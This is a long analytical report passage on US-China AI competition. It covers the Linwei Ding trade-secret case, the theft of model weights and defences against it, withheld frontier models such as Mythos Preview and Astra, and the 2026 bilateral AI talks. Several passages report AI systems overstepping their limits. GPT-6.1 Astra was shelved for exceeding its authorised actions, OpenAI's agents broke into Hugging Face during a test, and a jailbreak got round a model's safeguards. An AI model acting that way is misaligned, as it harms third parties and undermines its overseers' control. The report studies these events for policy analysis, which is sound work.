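People who have worked in both countries could make the rivalry calmer by helping each side judge the other accurately. In 1949, American analysts knew too little about Soviet physicists and engineers, and expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. An American researcher whose former classmates work at Moonshot is more likely to know what the company can do and whether its staff worry about the same dangers.

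Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' AI industries at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes a similar claim in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. She says the old exchange of people "kept each side legible to the other". This is an informed opinion, and neither she nor the Carnegie studies measured whether such ties changed what officials believed or did.

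There is at least as much evidence that the same ties cause alarm. Zegart and Johnston describe DeepSeek's returnees as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. Chinese engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had seized and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. Beijing's travel limits reflect the same fear on the Chinese side. They most affect senior people at the leading companies, who know most about Chinese models and would be most useful for American researchers to talk to.

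## Trade-secret theft and insider prosecutions

Engineers who change employers may take what they remember, but not the employer's files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied about 14,000 pages of Google's files while he was seeking a role in Chinese start-ups. An American court convicted him of stealing trade secrets but found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. Prosecutors did not show that anyone in China received the files. Ding took no model weights, and stealing a finished model's weights would do far more to change the balance between states than stealing the files he copied.

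### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that makes thousands of AI chips run as one machine. In May 2022, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. He began copying Google's files the same month. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted confidential material into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

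He continued this for about a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents. The government treated 105 of them as trade secrets and sorted those into seven categories. Three categories covered Google's own AI chip, the TPU, along with its machines and software. Two covered similar systems built around chips that Google buys, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between computers.

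### How Google found out

Google's security staff missed nearly all of this. The Wire China reported from the trial that copying through the notes app removed the author names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software looked for. The software also had to sort through about six million uploads and downloads a day.

In early December 2023, Google noticed Ding uploading 66 files. Ding told an investigator that he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the California office. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, but nobody caught the mismatch.

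Three weeks later, an outsider told Google that Ding had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as head of his own company, Zhisuan. Google then searched his records and found the earlier uploads. The FBI raided his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The judge later called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went undetected for 19 months, and was discovered because Ding advertised his Google experience on stage. A trained spy would not do that, so prosecutions probably catch the clumsier thieves and are a poor measure of how much theft there is.

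### The court accepted theft but not espionage

American law separates theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. When Ding tried to have the charges dismissed, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft (Courthouse News quotes the order).

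Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025, they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of espionage, one of each for every category of secret. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him of all 14 counts in less than three hours.

In August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the theft that prosecutors had presented to the jury ended in April 2023, while the evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from September onwards. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers, but prosecutors had not presented that download to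 the jury as a theft.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too light, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on espionage.

### Whether China gained anything

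Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Their case about China relied mainly on his promises. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Zhisuan listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, among its prospective customers. But Zhisuan had two full-time employees and was about three months old when the FBI arrived.

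The closest thing to a transfer was a video Ding sent to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, demonstrating what he presented as his own product. One of the programme's executives watched the video, which prosecutors said showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

Some knowledge could have reached China without the transfer of any files. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. He added that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. It is much harder for prosecutors to prove what an engineer explained in a meeting than to count the files he uploaded.

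### Other insiders

Other recent cases show that the public record seldom ties an insider at an AI company to a state. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI engineer is due to stand trial on 20 January 2027, accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models before moving to OpenAI, an American rival.

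A case from outside AI shows how insider theft can be linked to a state. Peter Williams, who worked for an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling its secret hacking tools. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says he stole eight of them between 2022 and 2025, and that the broker involved advertises to customers including the Russian government. Williams acted for money, but a state could still have ended up with the tools.

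In the other case, prosecutors accused companies in China's state-owned Pangang Group of stealing the method for making a white pigment. It was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the American economic espionage statute. The government dropped the charges mid-trial in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*, so no court decided whether Chinese officials had directed the theft.

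### Weights, methods and chip designs

A thief inside an AI company could take three quite different things.

| What the thief takes | What the follower saves | What the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The entire cost of developing that model | Chips to run it, and research to build the next one |
| Training methods | Failed experiments, and compute on each later model that uses the methods | Data, engineers and chips for its own training runs |
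| Chip designs | Years of design work | Factories, fast memory and working software |

Ding's files mostly belong in the last row, along with software for linking chips. China's main shortages are in chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, and a stolen design does little to relieve them. The linking software might be more useful, since Chinese developers already have large clusters and complain about the software for domestic chips. But Google wrote the linking software for its own machines.

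Under the earlier rough calculation of China's lag, stealing a training method that halved the compute a follower needed would shorten its lag by just under four months, provided the leader was already using the method. The benefit would last until better methods replaced the stolen one.

Stealing the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once, but the gap would reopen if the leader kept advancing. In Gan's main case, a follower that drew level through theft would be three months behind again after about five months, and nearly five months behind after a year. A single theft therefore helps only temporarily, unless the stolen model is good enough at AI research to speed up the follower's own work. Regular thefts would keep the follower close indefinitely.

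None of these cases confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The American government's accusations against Chinese developers in September 2026 concerned distillation (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). A state might still have stolen weights without the victim noticing or disclosing it.

The standard work on preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing staff, breaking into buildings and exploiting software flaws, and defined five levels of security to match five levels of attacker. The highest level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They concluded that developers could not yet reach it and would probably need help from national security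 agencies. Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and tightening controls on how data can leave.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how much data can leave a company's computers makes them harder to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computers holding the weights could send out only one gigabyte a day, the theft would take more than four years. But a company with millions of users sends out more than a gigabyte a day in ordinary answers, so it would need a separate limit for each group of machines, and an insider who could change the limit would defeat it. Documents are too small to protect this way, since all of Ding's would fit on a memory stick.

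### How much stolen technology has helped before

The best estimate of how much a state gains from industrial espionage comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the East German foreign intelligence service's register of what its informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. They assigned the material to industries, then tested whether the industries that received more of it gained more on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

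Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average productivity gap between East and West Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without East Germany's industrial spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information, and industries already close to the West German level gained most. East Germany still remained far less productive than West Germany. Because the spies didn't choose industries at random, those industries could have been improving partly for other reasons, although the result held up under many checks.

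Both patterns suggest that theft would help Chinese AI developers more than it helped the average East German factory. The Chinese developers are already within months of the frontier, and model weights are about as high in quality as stolen material can be.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that modern weapons have become so complex that plans and data are no longer enough to copy them, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of large organisations. Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, despite far better opportunities to spy.

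Ding's experience fits this argument. An expert witness for the defence said it was very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Chinese companies had reached similar conclusions for their own reasons. One employer turned Ding down partly because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. In April 2023, when Ding had already copied most of the files, a Chinese venture capital firm declined to invest because the pitch lacked detail on how to build the system.

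Weights are an exception to much of this. They contain the results of the developer's experience in a form that a computer can use directly, so the thief doesn't have to understand how the model was made. A state with enough chips and some competent engineers could run a stolen model within days, much as outside companies did with K3's published weights. Building a successor would still require that understanding, so theft is most dangerous when a state needs a capability only once, for example to find flaws in a rival's computer systems before the rival repairs them.

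### What discovery does to trust

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Stealing a rival's technology was among the most common moves. The game probably makes theft look too attractive, because players don't go to prison or lose export markets, but it does suggest that people who expect a decisive race see stealing as an obvious way to stay in it.

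The State Department responded to the Ding case on 19 October 2026 by imposing sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates. It used a law against trade-secret theft that the government had first applied that February, to the Russian broker in the Williams case. MiraclePlus, a venture firm that has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment, however, alleges that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan.

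The department said it imposed the sanctions because Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from theft. It therefore didn't need to show the link to Beijing that Chhabria had found unproven two months earlier. China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious", said that Chinese AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

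The same case can support each government's suspicions. Washington sees an engineer who copied secrets and offered his services to Chinese state bodies. Beijing can point to the acquittal and to Chhabria's comment in April 2025, recorded in Law360's *USA v. Ding*, that he "can't shake the feeling" prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country.

Companies also respond to theft by letting fewer employees see their work. That protects their lead, but it slows research when one team can't learn what another has tried. American laboratories also depend heavily on Chinese-born engineers, who may be the first to come under suspicion.

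A theft that nobody discovers causes less anger but could be more dangerous. The leader would go on planning around a lead it no longer had, as American analysts did in 1949, and might pause because it believed it had a year to spare. Neither government could easily verify a promise not to steal, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

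## Frontier models kept from the public

Published measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI leave out models that companies withhold from the public, so the American lead may be longer than measured. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026, and OpenAI later restricted one version of its Astra model and shelved another. Withholding a model blocks some kinds of fast following but not others, and gives rivals a new reason to be suspicious.

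### Which channels depend on release

Withholding a model hinders distillation most, because followers can't query it. To imitate a rival's product, a company also has to see it working, and outsiders can't study or adapt an open-weight model until its developer publishes the weights.

A follower can learn from an announcement alone that something is possible. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) more than 240 pages long. Chinese developers therefore learned immediately that a language model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but not how Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview.

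Theft, job moves and independent discovery don't require a public model. A spy can copy unreleased weights, a departing engineer remembers unreleased work, and a Chinese laboratory can find the same method through its own experiments. Withholding a model may even encourage theft, since it removes the easier ways of learning from the model.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. In outside tests, Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way to break out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

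On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, according to *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* (van Weelie, 2026). Anthropic therefore gave access to at least one competing developer of frontier models, Google, though its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work.

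Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

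The public got a Mythos-class model in June, nine weeks after the announcement and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had one. Fable 5's filters still blocked the hacking abilities that had worried Anthropic.

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

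The US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The US government will therefore know more about Anthropic's unreleased models than the Chinese government does.

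### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Critical is the top level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

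OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, but gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

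Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reach the public. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

### Safety, money and national security

| Case in 2026 | Who decided | Main reason given | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|
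| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | People could misuse its hacking skills | Older Claude models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | US government | National security | Older Claude models |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions, from September | OpenAI | People could misuse its hacking skills | Astra without those functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September | OpenAI | The model exceeded its authority | GPT-6 Astra |

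Anthropic said that it withheld Mythos Preview for safety reasons and that its formal safety policy had not required the decision. Simon Willison, a software developer with no evident stake in the model, thought the restriction sounded necessary. He reasoned in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that similar capabilities would spread before long and that the software industry needed time to prepare.

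A restricted release can also make money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and giving selected partners exclusive access to a tool is one way to win such customers. But short-term profit does not easily explain why Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months.

Developers also have a commercial motive to keep rivals from copying their models, and a national-security motive when those rivals are Chinese. Anthropic had already barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from using Claude in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) quotes the company's aim of preventing an American adversary from advancing in AI. Fable 5's filter on distillation requests serves the same purpose and has little to do with hacking.

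A company's reason for withholding a model affects how much of a lead the model gives it. A company that fears misuse by outsiders can still use the model for its own research. But if the company fears the model's behaviour, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, internal use is also dangerous, so the model may go unused.

### How withholding hides part of the lag

Suppose a leader releases every model three months after its staff start using it. In December, a follower matches a model the leader released in August. The follower is four months behind the public frontier but seven months behind the real one, because the leader's staff had the model in May.

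This sum uses the delay for the model that the follower has matched, not for the leader's newest one. If the leader had released its August model immediately and withheld only later models, the follower's lag in December would still be four months, and it would grow to seven once the follower was matching the withheld models.

The estimated lag for Mythos Preview depends heavily on the starting date. scaling01 forecasts that a Chinese model will match it eleven months after its announcement, which is nine months after the public got Fable 5 and more than twelve months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

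Shen reported a claim that Kimi K3 had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks". That claim has the same weakness, because it was based on a ranking of released models. When K3 came out, Fable 5 had been public for five weeks, but Anthropic's staff had been using a Mythos-class model for 20 weeks.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internal deployment in general, because companies also use their public models for sensitive internal work. Outsiders cannot easily judge what unreleased models can do, or how much harm would follow if an adversary stole one.

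### If private models speed up research

If a private model helps the leader build the next model faster, and the next model helps even more, the follower could fall further behind with each generation instead of staying a fixed time behind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release because the models that companies use privately affect what they can release later, and when.

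Suppose two developers start level, and the leader's models make its research faster by an illustrative 10% each quarter. The table shows how far ahead the leader gets, in months of progress at the original pace.

| Time since the start | Lead if the follower never speeds up | Lead if the follower gets equal tools six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 years | 10.3 months | 5.2 months |
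| 3 years | 28.2 months | 10.3 months |

The capability gap widens in both columns. But if the follower gets the same tools six months late, its lag in time never exceeds six months, because it speeds up just as the leader did. If it never gets them, its lag reaches about 11 months after three years and keeps growing. Fast following could therefore continue as research speeds up, as long as followers can build, buy or steal research tools about as good as the leader's.

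The companies report rapid automation of their own research. Anthropic said in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

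Neither report shows that overall progress has sped up by a similar amount. In Anthropic's April system card, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs compute to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of overall progress. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

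Anthropic found that its models had improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where it divided the data. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the speedup to human discoveries, but admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are secret. In several cases, staff first believed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery by itself, but when they checked, they found that it had contributed less than they thought or had carried out a person's plan.

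Later public results don't show a runaway acceleration either. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its average pace since September 2024. But the index leaves out private models, so an acceleration inside a company would appear in it only after a delay.

Security can also slow a leader down. OpenAI says that protecting its research systems has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, the company paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

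It is uncertain whether companies will keep their best research models private. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that asked researchers about this. Of the 20 who gave clear answers, half expected companies to keep these models private and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it private because it was expensive to run and easy to distil, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and boasting to spread the capability anyway.

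### How China responded

Chinese companies had grown used to getting around American restrictions. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that Ant, for example, gave its employees Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business. Other companies sold replacements for Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours of news of Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, offered Claude users free tokens and software for switching to its own model.

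Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Fable 5's restrictions were much harder to get round. A Chinese company might get an account by using a false address or a foreign subsidiary, but Fable 5 would still pass some of the company's requests to Opus 4.8.

Chinese officials were more worried about Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report from August that they saw it as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use. They were preparing sanctions and other measures against American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Sanctions would do Anthropic little harm, because it doesn't operate in China.

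In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had also talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington was gaining. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights later that month, so any limits did not yet cover all advanced models. If China did restrict access, American testers would find it much harder to measure how far behind Chinese developers were.

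### Whether secrecy makes the rivalry safer

Withholding Mythos Preview probably lengthened the American lead, and partners used the time to repair software. Organisations in China use much of the same software and can install the same updates. The repairs leave both countries with fewer flaws to exploit, which should make the rivalry a little safer.

But Beijing can't check whether American agencies with access to Mythos 5 are reporting the flaws they find or saving them for attacks. The published test results alarmed Chinese officials, who had no access to the model and couldn't test it themselves. Complete secrecy would have avoided that alarm for a while, but the shock would have been greater if the model had later leaked or been used in an attack.

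A follower that suspects a hidden lead has a reason to steal, if only to find out how large the lead is. It may also overestimate the lead, as the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had in the 1950s, and refuse to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model how a delay before release affects restraint by two competing companies. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this by "pacing", which means developing no faster than safety research allows.

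Each company sees a rival's new model only after a delay of L. If safe development proceeds at a fraction g of full speed, a company that secretly races at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With g at one half and a delay of six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. The results in the table follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a constant risk, with illustrative values: g is 0.5, a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 82%, a year of a rival's progress cuts them by 39%, and both companies discount the future at 20% a year.

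| Approximate annual risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 3 months |
| 7% | 6 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 20% | 54 months |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

On these numbers, a delay like the 15 weeks between Anthropic's first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would be compatible with pacing at a 7% risk but not at 6%. A short delay doesn't guarantee restraint, because in the model both companies race if each expects the other to, whatever the delay.

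The formal model also assumes that a hidden AI model brings its developer no benefit and endangers nobody until its release. If hidden models speed up research, racing in secret is more rewarding than the formula implies, and companies could tolerate only shorter delays. If hidden models can themselves cause a disaster, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests they might, a company has more reason not to race in secret.

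Fudenberg and Koh recommend letting outside evaluators track a company's internal progress, so that rivals hear about it before release. A leader could do this without giving up its technical advantage, because followers can't distil a model from its test scores. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos Preview, publishing the model's results six weeks after its staff began using it and nine weeks before the public could use anything similar.

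## American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. These talks are the best place to look for evidence that a narrowing gap in AI calms rivals. But neither government promised to slow its developers, and the American officials who defended the talks said the United States' lead had made them possible.

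### From Beijing to Chengdu

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took charge of the American side, said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

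Beijing had other priorities for the talks. Analysts told Reuters that Chinese officials wanted to discuss Anthropic's Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks as a source of information about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such information could reassure a leading state that overestimates its rival, but it could also show that state where to apply pressure.

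In July, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation at meetings in Chengdu. The city hosted an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) gathering of senior technology officials that month, with Americans among them, according to CNBC's *A U.S.-China debate that's becoming bigger than tariffs*. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. Reuters attributes their questions to the wider dispute over distillation, so the Chengdu meetings may have had little to do with them.

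On 9 September, a day after American security agencies issued an advisory on distillation, China's Commerce Ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures in the same statement, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). Later that month, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI during their regular consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

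### What the September texts say

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November". Both lists include a communication channel for incidents. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted their September discussions as the first.

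Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is harmless, but the name was one of the few specific points in the text.

The texts give few of the details needed to run the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other (*US, China plan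 AI incident channel*). He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

The channel would be most useful after an accident, when one government needs to convince the other that it isn't under attack. Kyle Chan gave VOA the example of an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital. But reporting an accident can reveal secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model that escaped its developer's control. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

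The leaders also described their broader understanding differently. Both lists commit the countries to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness includes not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages" (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*). Xi had told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was far ahead, intended to stay there and didn't want to "open it up" to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

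### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The same week, he said he was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

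The Commerce Department issued its rule on chips in foreign data centres on 16 November, as Trump was about to leave for Asia. Beijing said the next day that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The timing was provocative, but pressure had accompanied the talks all year.

| Date in 2026 | Talks | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| July | Meetings in Chengdu | Bessent threatens sanctions over distillation |
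| 8 and 9 September | China offers discussions | US agencies accuse six companies, and China threatens countermeasures |
| 24 to 26 September | Agreement on the dialogue and incident channel | Trump rules out slowing down or sharing the American lead |
| 10 to 17 November | Bessent sets out aims for the dialogue | New chip rule, and China threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The chip rule takes effect |

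The summit may still have delayed some American restrictions, though it did not stop the November rule. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that he saw no sense in wanting to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics.

At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to China's account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for building a stable relationship (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The account announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session that both governments had planned for that month.

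Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He therefore seems willing to let China catch up with older American technology but not with the newest.

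The AI commitments were weaker than the nuclear commitments the leaders made the same day. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). That declaration also limits no weapons, but all three leaders endorsed the same text.

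### Parity, alarm or trade

Near parity in AI is a weak explanation for why the two governments started talking. In May, Bessent said he did not think the United States would be discussing AI with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them worldwide. His view resembles Anthropic's argument that Beijing will cooperate more readily when the American lead is large.

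China's progress in AI probably made the talks more useful to Washington. The United States can't keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists by controlling American companies alone if Chinese developers publish the weights of models only months behind American ones. Bessent's aim would have made much less sense if Chinese models had been years behind.

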